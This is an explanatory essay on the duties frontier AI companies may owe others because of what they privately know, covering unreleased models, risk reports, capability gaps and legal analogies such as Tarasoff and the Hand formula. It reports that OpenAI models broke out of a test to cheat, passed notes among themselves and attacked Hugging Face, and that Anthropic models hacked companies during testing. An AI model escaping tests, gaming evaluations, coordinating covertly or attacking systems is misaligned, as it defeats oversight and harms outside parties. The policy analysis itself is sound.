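# What AI companies owe others because of what they privately know about frontier AI

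## What AI companies know that outsiders do not

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, announced in March 2026 that it was setting up a research body called the Anthropic Institute. Anthropic wrote that the Institute would have access to "information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess" and would use it to report candidly on what the company was learning. The Institute's list of questions included what should happen if AI systems begin to improve themselves, and "who in the world should be made aware".

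Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Privileged information is what they know about their models, research and accidents that outsiders cannot find out. People disagree about whether holding such information gives a company a duty to others, and much depends on which information is at issue. Some want the companies to tell the public. Others want them to tell governments and a few vetted parties first, or to keep most of it private, because the information can also help rivals and attackers.

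### The kinds of privileged information

Some of what AI companies privately know concerns the abilities of unreleased models, which their staff may use every day but the public cannot. In August 2026, Anthropic described one called "Model 2". It appeared stronger than Mythos, the company's top model, and Anthropic had no plan to release it, according to Axios in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Later that year, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years, according to Mills in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). Outsiders could read the proof but had no way to test what else the model could do.

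Training methods are closer to an ordinary trade secret. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes improvements in algorithms and model design that get more ability out of the same computing power, which Anthropic has sometimes called "compute multipliers". A rival that learned of one could presumably train a better model on the chips it already had. But the secrecy also covers information relevant to safety. For example, a developer can filter its training data to keep a model from learning information useful for biological weapons, and auditors who cannot see the data will struggle to judge what the filtering achieved.

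Only the company can measure the pace of its internal research, so outsiders depend on what it decides to publish. AI R&D acceleration is the degree to which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices (figures from the same post, cited in Liberty's *Living One Model Ahead*, 2026). OpenAI argued in September that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are driving research inside the companies, and in November it published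 a second set of measurements, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*.

AI companies can also know more than outsiders about their models' misbehaviour. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people, disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. According to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, the attack came from OpenAI's own models, which had broken out of a test so that they could cheat on it, and the agents had been passing notes to one another for months beforehand. Hugging Face could see the break-in, but OpenAI held the records of the test and the months before it. Anthropic's models also hacked three companies during testing that summer.

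Models also find weaknesses in systems that belong to someone else, so the AI company can learn of a flaw that the system's owner doesn't know about. The most discussed case is the cryptographic weaknesses that unreleased models found in 2026.

Finally, AI companies have data on how people use AI. Anthropic has one team that studies how people use AI and another that tracks its effects on jobs and the wider economy. A developer can observe, for instance, which parts of their work programmers or accountants hand over to a model, and may notice a change before it appears in any labour survey. But because other businesses build products on the same few models, even the developer may not know every way people use them.

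### From training to release

A model first learns from a very large body of text and other data. The developer then refines it, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Outsiders normally see nothing during training, but staff save and test intermediate versions, so the company has a fair idea of the model's abilities well before it is finished.

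The company then deploys the model internally, where employees use it to write code, run experiments and test the model itself. This period usually lasts weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities useful for cyberattacks, internally for at least six weeks before telling the public that it existed. The company benefits considerably from this period. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September 2026 that the model Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it was not generally available, and that the jump in productivity had let his team move some of its plans forward by six months.

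Releasing a model takes further work, much of which does not help the company's own research. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) lists filters that catch dangerous requests, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud partners, legal review, and extra training in things researchers do not need, like slide design. He expects companies to become less willing to do this work as progress speeds up. Companies can also withhold a model for safety reasons, and governments can restrict its release. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public for over four months, and the US government had placed export controls on Claude Fable and restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Companies never release some models, such as Model 2.

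Most outsiders get their first detailed account of a model from its system card, the document in which the developer describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. When it appears has depended largely on custom and voluntary promises. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recorded that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety results, despite having committed to publish reports on all significant new public models, and that OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. Until Google published its results, nobody outside the company could be sure that it had done any safety testing. A system card also may not describe the model that employees use. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September 2026 that companies often run models internally with safeguards switched off, so their published evaluations may not represent actual use. Both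 OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that this was the case in the summer's incidents.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, pointed out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that many safety policies of the time tied testing to public release, much as a car maker runs crash tests before selling a car. This approach makes sense when the main danger is to the customer, but it misses what can go wrong while the model is still inside the company.

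Risk reports partly fill this gap. In them, a developer periodically argues how dangerous its models are, including, in some cases, models it will never sell. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) begins with sabotage, the possibility that a model would work against the people relying on it, and assesses that risk using experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the results of alignment tests. Some of the evidence behind such reports is thin, and most readers cannot inspect it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members to judge whether its models could automate research, because the models had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

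In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It published one version of the report and shared a fuller, private version with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR acted here as an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests a developer's models or examines its claims. Such evaluators are among the few outsiders who see any of the internal period as it happens, and they see what the company agrees to show them.

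### Information asymmetry as a problem for governments

An information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the others lack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) treats it as an institutional obstacle to managing AI risks. Over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries, guided the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

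Outsiders know less than AI companies partly because of secrecy and partly because of cost. Companies withhold information about training data, and they have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Training a leading model also costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, and on the same trend the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Sceptics can repeat the experiment in most sciences, but hardly any university could afford to train a leading model, even with full instructions. Publication alone would therefore not give outsiders the same knowledge as the companies. They would also need access to the models or to computing power.

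The consequences also affect people who never use AI. Bengio and colleagues find that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems, and about which safeguards work. Partly for the same reason, there are still few outside checks on whether companies follow their own safety policies. Someone harmed by an AI system may be unable to trace the harm to a design choice, because companies do not publish full information about their risk management. Bengio and colleagues also report some progress, including new rules on transparency and incident reporting and better open models for researchers to study. They were writing in February 2026, before the summer's incidents, and could not quantify the gap between internal and public systems.

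### How far internal models are ahead

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who described unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones. Her sources are anonymous, and their description is not a measurement. The closest thing to one comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The original index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests of AI models into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explanatory page, traces the method to item response theory, a statistical technique used in school exams. The method gives each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D, chosen to fit the known results. In the standard form of the theory, a model's expected score on a test is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a is how sharply that test separates strong models from weak ones. A model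 can therefore get a score without taking every test. Anthropic's index, the AECI, uses about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

Jacob Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026) used a published chart of AECI scores to compare the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September. The average gap was about 5 points. It was 5.4 after allowing for a period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable, and 4.5 on another basis.

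At the chart's recent trend of about 29 points a year, 5 points are two months of progress. Cotra notes that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed over the year to October 2026, so at the earlier pace the same 5 points would have taken about four months. Five points is roughly the difference in ability between OpenAI's o1 and o3, which were released four months apart and are 4.4 points apart on Epoch AI's public index. Patel's worry about the future follows from the same arithmetic, since a two-month delay left the public about 2.4 points behind at the old speed and leaves it nearly 5 behind at the new one.

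Other readings of the chart give smaller gaps. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, compared two internal models with public models of the same dates and found gaps of only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. This is compatible with Brinton's average, which includes the long period when Anthropic was using Mythos Preview and the public could not, and is higher as a result. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, suspected that the index understated the difference, because Model 2 was just 1.5 points ahead although Anthropic called it a noticeable improvement for internal use.

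Brinton's figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It covers one company and stops in September, so it excludes the models behind the November reports. It rests on scores in a chart from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and outsiders cannot recompute those scores. The chart dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which leaves out any earlier use by a small team. Before publication, Anthropic redacted from the assessment most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

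### Who could be told

A company can share what it knows with several audiences. The public includes AI users, people whose work AI may change, and voters. Governments can act on warnings and can keep them confidential. Evaluators have the skill to check a company's claims and may accept conditions on what they publish. Rivals are mostly an unintended audience, and Anthropic said it made its redactions to avoid speeding up other developers.

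Investors are the newest group. In early November 2026 Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra summarises the threshold as capabilities advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic addressed the warning to prospective shareholders, but an S-1 is public, so OpenAI could read it too. A private briefing to a ministry or an evaluator would have kept the news from rivals and everyone else.

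## Why private knowledge can create a duty to others

People and companies can usually keep what they know to themselves. A shop does not have to publish its sales figures, and in many places a passer-by who notices a loose roof tile has no legal duty to warn anyone. Anyone who claims that AI companies must share some of what they know therefore has to explain why their knowledge is different. There are six main arguments for such a duty, and each is stronger for some kinds of private knowledge than for others.

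### Warning people about a danger

A duty to warn is an obligation to tell people about a danger that one knows of and they do not. The best-known legal case began in 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman after she returned from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. They detained him, decided that he was rational and let him go, and the head of the psychiatry department then told staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

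Tarasoff's parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (Tobriner, 1976), a majority of the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that might mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else.

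But knowing about the danger was not enough to create the duty. Under the common law, a person normally does not have to warn others about what someone else may do. Courts make an exception when the person has a special relationship with the potential attacker or victim, as a therapist does with a patient. The police had no such relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, so the court found that they had no duty to warn her, even though the psychologist had told them about Poddar.

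An AI company arguably has a similar relationship with its users, whose conversations it can scan for threats. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in June 2025 after its systems flagged her account, but did not refer her to the police (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). Canadian police alleged that she killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The province sued OpenAI that September (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026), alleging that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).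 *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) argues that a duty on AI companies to protect or warn would clarify the uncertain law on their liability.

Tumbler Ridge resembles the Tarasoff case because both concern one dangerous person, but most of what AI companies privately know is not like this. A company that learns its unreleased model can find flaws in banking software has no equivalent of a patient and no particular victim in mind. A manufacturer's duty to warn is a closer comparison, because product law commonly requires manufacturers to warn of hazards that users would not otherwise expect, whoever the users are. *Deception and Withholding Information in Sales* (Carson, 2001) gives the example of someone selling a car with anti-lock brakes, who should tell the buyer not to pump them because pumping can lengthen the stopping distance. Someone who sells guns does not have to explain that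 guns are dangerous, since almost everybody knows. By the same reasoning, an AI company should warn about surprising abilities more than familiar ones. The comparison is weaker for a model that the company never sells, because there are no buyers to warn and the people at risk may have no dealings with the company.

Warnings can also do harm. Justice Clark, who dissented in *Tarasoff*, predicted that the new duty would increase violence overall. He expected that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts, and that some who could have been helped would become violent. Similarly, if an AI company reported users too readily, they might move to a model that nobody monitors.

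### Being able to help

Companies can sometimes prevent harm that they did nothing to cause. In *The Ethical Investor* (1972), a book on what universities should do with their shares, John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann proposed the Kew Gardens principle, named after the part of New York where a man murdered Kitty Genovese in 1964. Newspapers reported that dozens of neighbours had seen or heard the attack and done nothing, though later accounts found this exaggerated. Under the principle, the duty to help depends on four conditions:

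- Need: someone faces serious harm.
- Proximity: the potential helper knows about the harm, or should know. Physical distance matters less.
- Capability: the helper can do something useful without an unreasonable sacrifice.
- Last resort: nobody else is likely to help.

Suppose a company's unreleased model finds a flaw in the software that hospitals use to control drug pumps. The need is obvious, and the company knows about the flaw and can easily report it to the software's maker. The company may also be the last resort, if no other model is good enough to find the flaw, though that probably won't be true for long. Brinton estimated that Anthropic's best internal models were about two months ahead of its public ones, so other people might soon be able to find the flaw too. Some of them would be attackers, so the need would grow even as others became able to help.

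The principle was not originally applied to companies in this way. According to *The University Portfolio and Social Responsibility* (Peat 1973), it was introduced to argue that universities should act as shareholders, while corporations themselves were held responsible only for avoiding and correcting the harm they cause. Peat thought the principle was just a metaphor, and complained that it came down to telling anyone who could do anything about a social injury to try, "no matter how futile the effort may appear".

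The law is less demanding than this. Weinrib explains in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue* that common-law countries impose no general duty to rescue unless there is a special relationship, because their courts distinguish between causing harm and failing to prevent it. Some business ethicists take a position in between. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Nien-hê Hsieh, a professor of legal studies, has argued that rescue can justify corporate duties in special circumstances, and asks how managers can respond to calls for help without undermining the business. Emailing the maker of the pump software clearly would not undermine the business, but stopping the company's own research for a year to look for flaws in other hospital equipment probably would.

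### Having created the risk

A person who digs a hole in a road has to fence it off or warn drivers, even if a pedestrian who finds the same hole can legally walk past. AI companies are often in the digger's position. They build the models, decide how to use them, and know about the dangers because they ran the tests. This argument supports a stronger duty than a bystander's, and it doesn't depend on the company being the last resort. It also fits the "moral minimum" in *The Ethical Investor*, which is the duty to avoid and correct the harm one causes.

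*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) extends the argument to frontier AI. It argues that general-purpose models can be a threat because of what they can do, whatever use their makers intend, and that developers therefore need wider duties of care. Those duties could begin before a model goes on sale. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should provide evidence that the models they use internally are safe. They divide the information companies should disclose into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

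It can be hard to say who created a particular risk. When OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, the danger clearly came from OpenAI's own work. But when a company's model finds a weakness in an old encryption method, the company has only discovered a weakness that already existed. Its duty to warn then rests more on its ability to help, at least until the company releases the model or somebody steals it. After that, the company has made an attack more likely.

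Some risks come from several companies at once. If each is hurrying because the others are, each can say that its own share of the danger is small and that it would only fall behind by speaking up alone. Polluting industries have made a similar excuse. According to Peat, *The Ethical Investor* accepted that one firm might not be able to afford to clean up by itself, but still blamed firms that did not push for action across the industry. By the same reasoning, an AI company that cannot safely disclose something alone could owe others an effort to get every developer to disclose it.

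### Consent to risk

A patient's agreement to an operation means little if the surgeon has hidden the chance of complications. The argument from consent applies the same reasoning to AI. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk they have not accepted, and they cannot accept a risk they have never heard of, so a company that knows of such a risk must tell them about it.

The argument for a duty to people who use AI products has some support in fiduciary law, which requires people such as trustees and lawyers to act in someone else's interest. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes treating the developers of AI assistants similarly. A duty of candour would require them to disclose the material facts that users need to protect their own interests. They would also have to monitor long conversations for patterns of harm that users cannot see themselves, and act on what they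 found.

The argument is harder to apply to everyone else. A water company's customers could suffer from an AI-assisted attack without ever having used a chatbot, and they have no relationship with the developer like a client's with a lawyer. The developer also can't ask each of them for permission. If everyone exposed to a risk had to agree, one person could stop a new airport or power station. In practice, people let governments accept many risks for them. So the need for consent is a good reason to inform individuals when they can act on the information, perhaps by avoiding a product or replacing an old password system. When people can't avoid a risk on their own, the need for consent is mainly a reason to inform whoever decides on their behalf.

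### Honesty in business

Philosophers have argued for decades about how much sellers must tell buyers. Holley (1998), in *Information Disclosure in Sales*, argues that salespeople should generally disclose what a buyer would need to judge reasonably whether to buy. Carson proposes a narrower rule with four duties, each of which holds unless something outweighs it. A seller should warn customers of potential hazards, refrain from lying and deception, answer questions fully and honestly, and not steer customers towards purchases that the seller has reason to think will harm them.

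One of Carson's objections to Holley is that a rule requiring sales assistants to supply whatever information the buyer needs may demand too much, because an assistant in a large store cannot know everything about every product. Holley (2002), in *Alternative Approaches to Applied Ethics*, replied that Carson's criticisms rested largely on a misunderstanding. The dispute matters less for frontier AI. A developer may not know about unusual uses of its model, but it has tested the model far more thoroughly than an assistant has tested the store's products, and it can hardly claim not to know the results.

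Carson defends his four duties with a version of the golden rule. If I say it is permissible to treat someone a certain way, I cannot consistently object when somebody treats me the same way in similar circumstances. AI companies buy chips, cloud services and security software, and would presumably object if a supplier knew one of these products was hazardous and concealed that from them.

Sellers can still keep many things private. *Common-Law Disclosure Duties and the Sin of Omission* (Krawiec and Zeiler, 2005) lists factors that might affect whether someone has to disclose, including the type of information, the type of transaction and how the person acquired the information. The last factor is important for AI companies because they spend heavily on research, and they would have less reason to do it if they had to give away every useful result. The same concern is one reason trade secrets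 are protected. This seems a good reason to let a company keep an efficient training method to itself. It is a much weaker reason to let the company hide a hazard from a customer, who needs to know about the danger but not the method. The ethics of selling also doesn't cover people who aren't buying, including most of those who would suffer from a large AI accident.

### Control over public decisions

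Voters and their representatives have to decide whether to restrict AI research that speeds itself up. Only the companies can measure how fast that research is going, so they could influence the decision by reporting just the reassuring figures, without saying anything false. According to the argument from democratic control, such decisions belong to the public, the public cannot make them properly without the main facts, and a company should not gain power over the result merely because it alone has those facts.

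*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes the related problem that private companies already set rules on speech, visibility and access for very large numbers of people, often outside the institutions the public recognises as having authority. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) offers a scale for judging the accountability of such arrangements. Accountability requires information, a debate in which those responsible must answer for themselves, and a judgement that can have consequences. The scale rates accountability as "strained" when the information depends on self-reporting. By that standard, a government that relied on Anthropic's and OpenAI's own measurements of their research would be in a weak position even if every number were correct.

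More disclosure would not by itself give the public control, because people could read all of a company's test results and still have no say in what it did next. Abiri argues in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) that transparency is not the same as democratic authorisation, and that public institutions should have the authority to choose the principles that govern AI systems. An elected government might also decide to keep some facts secret, as governments do with weapons designs. Democratic control therefore requires companies to inform the people who can lawfully decide, but leaves open whether they must inform everybody.

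### Four duties that people often confuse

Suppose a company's unreleased model finds a flaw in the software that runs pumps at several hundred water utilities. The company might then have four duties: not to deceive, to warn, to answer when asked, and not to exploit what it knows.

It would break the first if it told the utilities that its models had found no problems. In his later book *Lying and Deception*, Carson takes the central feature of deception to be intentionally causing others to believe something that one thinks is false or does not think is true, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Saying nothing usually does not count as deception, but Carson makes an exception if there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide the information. His example is a tax adviser who fails to mention an exemption that would save a client a lot of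 money. The reviewer doubts that this is deception, because the adviser may not intend to cause a false belief.

Their disagreement matters for system cards and risk reports. Some companies have promised to publish these documents, and readers expect them to mention serious known hazards. On Carson's view, leaving out a major hazard could be deception, while on the reviewer's view that would depend on what the company meant readers to believe. Both would condemn a company that confidently called a model safe while hiding serious evidence to the contrary to make its case look stronger.

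The duty to warn applies even if nobody asks. The company could say nothing false about the pumps and still fail in this duty by leaving the utilities exposed. A duty to answer begins when someone asks, and it depends partly on who is asking. A utility asking about its own pumps has a better claim to an answer than a curious journalist. Carson adds that a seller who cannot or will not answer completely should say so. An AI company can therefore decline to describe the flaw without being dishonest, as long as it doesn't pretend to have answered.

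Exploiting the knowledge is a separate wrong. The company might bet against the software maker's shares, or use the flaw to get into a competitor's network. It could do either without deceiving anyone, and warning the utilities afterwards would not make up for having done so. A fiduciary relationship strictly prohibits this kind of exploitation. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* includes private benefit among the purposes for which a fiduciary might misuse her authority.

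The duty not to deceive is the easiest to justify, since it applies to everyone and usually requires little more than staying silent. A duty to warn can be expensive or dangerous to carry out, so whether it applies depends much more on the facts.

### Weighing a warning

American negligence law has a formula for weighing the burden of precautions against the risk of harm. It comes from Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, which concerned the Anna C, a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944. The barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller pierced its hull, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but their crews did not know it was leaking, and the attendant who should have been on board had been away for 21 hours.

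Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for not taking a precaution if

B < P × L.

Hand did not think this produced one rule for all barges, because an attendant has to go ashore sometimes and the risk is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour. He held only that the company should have had someone on board during working hours in daylight, unless the attendant had an excuse for being away. The case also bears on warnings, because an attendant could not have stopped the collision but could have noticed the leak and called for help.

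The formula needs two additions before it can be used for warnings. A warning rarely prevents all of the harm, so let a be the share of the expected harm that it would avert. It may also cause harm, for instance by telling attackers where to look, so let H be the expected harm from the warning itself. A company should then warn if

B + H < a × P × L.

The following numbers for the water pumps are invented. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance of finding the flaw on their own and using it, and the attack would cause $500 million of damage. The expected loss is $10 million. The company can warn the software's maker privately or publish the flaw at once. Publishing it would reach more utilities, but also more attackers.

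| Invented figures, $ million | Private warning | Immediate publication |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm averted (a) | 50% | 60% |
| Expected harm averted (a × P × L) | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Expected harm from the warning (H) | 0.5 | 15.0 |
| Cost to the company (B) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Net benefit compared with silence | +4.2 | −9.2 |

With these figures, the company should warn the maker and not publish yet. If the other figures stay the same, publishing becomes better than silence once the chance that attackers find the flaw by themselves passes about 5%, and better than a private warning once it passes about 29%.

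One weakness of the formula is that the company makes the estimates and bears B, while strangers suffer most of L. The company therefore has an incentive to exaggerate the burden and danger of speaking and to play down the risk of staying silent. For a possible catastrophe, P may be a guess and L enormous, so a small change in the guess can reverse the result. The formula also doesn't establish whether the company had a duty in the first place. A court normally has to find a duty of care before it asks whether someone took enough care. In ethics, the six arguments similarly address whether a duty exists.

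### Duties to owners

The economist Milton Friedman would have rejected much of this. In *A Friedman doctrine*, Friedman (1970) argued that an executive works for a company's owners and should run the business as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". He thought an executive who spends the owners' money on a social cause is in effect taxing them and deciding how to use the proceeds, although the executive is unelected and may know little about the problem. For example, he objected to a company spending more on reducing pollution than its own interests or the law require, and he would presumably have objected to costly warnings to strangers too.

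His doctrine still supports the duty not to deceive, because it requires companies to compete "without deception or fraud". It also permits disclosure that the law requires or that owners want. He accepted that owners may have aims other than profit, which matters for a company like Anthropic, whose legal form allows its directors to weigh the public interest alongside financial returns.

Friedman's reasons also support secrecy less than his conclusion suggests. He thought markets were legitimate because, ideally, everyone involved takes part voluntarily and benefits. People haven't agreed to a risk they have never heard of, and the harm they bear is as much like a tax as the costs to shareholders. His point about executives' lack of expertise also applies less to disclosure. An AI executive may be no better than anyone else at deciding how society should respond to fast AI progress, but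 does know how fast the company's research is going. Reporting this leaves the political decision to others, whereas withholding it comes closer to making the decision for them, which is what Friedman objected to.

Friedman's view still conflicts with the arguments above when a warning would cost shareholders a great deal and the company neither created the danger nor promised to report it. In that case, someone who shares his starting point has little reason to accept those arguments.

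### Uncertain knowledge

Companies are often unsure what their models can do, and a test result may be wrong, so it could seem unfair to hold them responsible for failing to pass on a guess. The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies made a similar argument in the Tarasoff case, citing research suggesting that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right.

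Tobriner replied that the law requires only reasonable skill and care, and does not treat a mistake as negligence just because things turned out badly. He also argued that a warning needs less evidence than confinement, because it does far less harm to the patient. The court had recently required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could confine someone as a mentally disordered sex offender. AI companies can follow the same principle. An early and ambiguous sign that a model can help make a biological weapon might justify a confidential call to a government expert, but not yet a public announcement.

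The pump example leads to the same conclusion. It assumes a 2% chance of an attack, but with the other invented figures unchanged, a private warning is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.3%, so the company needs only a rough estimate.

Justice Mosk agreed that the Tarasoff suit could go ahead, but he thought therapists should have to warn only if they had actually predicted violence. Asking what they should have predicted, he thought, would lead into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". His rule would be fairer to a company that had tested carefully and missed a danger, but it would also let a company avoid the duty by skipping the tests most likely to find one. The majority's standard removes the incentive to skip tests, but it needs an accepted idea of what competent testing involves. Therapists had professional standards, however imperfect, whereas the methods for testing frontier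 models are still changing quickly.

False alarms also do harm. Justice Clark pointed out that many patients make threats but few carry them out, so cautious therapists would issue many needless warnings. A government that received a hundred vague alerts from AI companies each week might miss the serious one.

### Whether a company can have duties at all

Friedman also wrote that "only people can have responsibilities", and that a corporation is an artificial person. If he is right, it may be a mistake to say that OpenAI or Anthropic owes anyone anything, but the researchers and executives who hold the information would still have duties, because they are people. Friedman accepted that an executive has personal responsibilities, including to his conscience and his country, and that these may lead him to leave his job. Courts also hold organisations responsible without deciding whether they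 have minds. Hand made the barge company bear a third of the loss from the sinking because its employee was absent, and the Tarasoff ruling allowed the suit to continue against the university as well as four of its clinicians.

Leaving everything to individuals would also work badly, because the person who sees a danger is often not the one who decides what to do about it. Poddar's psychologist wanted him confined, but the psychologist's superior overruled the decision. British Columbia similarly alleges that OpenAI staff recommended calling the police and that the company's leadership refused. Current and former AI company employees asked for a "right to warn" in a 2024 open letter, partly because people can lose their jobs for speaking out.

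In a large company, there may be nobody who knows enough to give a warning. One team may know that a model misbehaved in a test, another that engineers have given the model access to important systems, and a third that the usual safeguards are off. Each fact might look harmless to the people who know it. Someone has to be responsible for putting the facts together, and only management can arrange that.

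## The case for telling the public

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wants AI companies and the evaluators who study them to publish most of their evidence about loss-of-control risk, the risk that people permanently lose control of AI systems. She bases this more on how science works than on anyone's right to know. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that the industry will need shared safety standards, and that nobody can write good ones while the evidence stays inside a few companies.

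### Evidence for a young science

An inspector can check a new house against the building code because engineers have spent a long time learning why houses fall down. Cotra thinks AI has nothing like this yet. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but Cotra, citing Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says it is hard to know whether training made the model behave better or just taught it to do well on the tests.

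She therefore thinks that much of the recent talk about auditing AI companies is premature. An auditor needs a precise claim to check, and most of what companies say about control is too vague to prove or disprove. The field first needs a lot more evidence from both the companies and outside investigators.

Cotra wants that evidence to be public partly so that rival companies can learn from it. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share detailed information in private, so their researchers learn from each other's papers, system cards and risk reports. These rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy a method of monitoring models and test whether it works. Publication would also let outside scientists take part. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they gain less than company employees do from moving fast, so they might accept less risk.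 It would also be harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator, because other scientists could see how good the investigation was.

Cotra's example is METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. METR published an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code. She tells careful readers of the report that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine".

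This argument is strongest for information about safety tests, monitoring and accidents, and much weaker for training tricks that only make models cheaper or more capable. But it can be hard to know in advance which facts matter for safety, so Cotra would ideally make much more public. *Total research transparency would be nice*, from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a deal between the United States and China. Under the deal, everybody could see almost anything that any one AI researcher could see, including training code and the results of experiments. Only customer data, the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a little else would stay secret.

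When METR prepared a report on several companies, it had to show that each question was clearly connected to misalignment, so it couldn't just ask the companies to describe their training in detail. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the staff whether they know of any unlocked doors. Cotra accepts that full openness would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of America's lead over China, and she expects a more limited system will have to do.

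### From four proposals to a company's framework

The campaign for public disclosure took shape in October 2024, soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier AI. In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed that companies tell the public when a model still in development reaches a major new capability. Companies would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, publish their arguments about safety and risk, and protect employees who report problems.

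The first proposal directly addresses unreleased models. Under such a rule, Anthropic would probably have had to announce Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities when it noticed them, rather than weeks later.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposes a law that would cover only the largest developers, perhaps those with around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. Each would publish a "Secure Development Framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces severe risks, including those from biological weapons and misaligned models. It would also publish a system card with every new model, summarising the tests, their results and the safeguards. Companies could redact sensitive details from both documents. Lying about compliance with the framework would be illegal, partly so that existing laws would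 protect employees who exposed the lie. The full text of the proposal would also require each company to name a compliance officer and keep old versions of the framework for at least five years.

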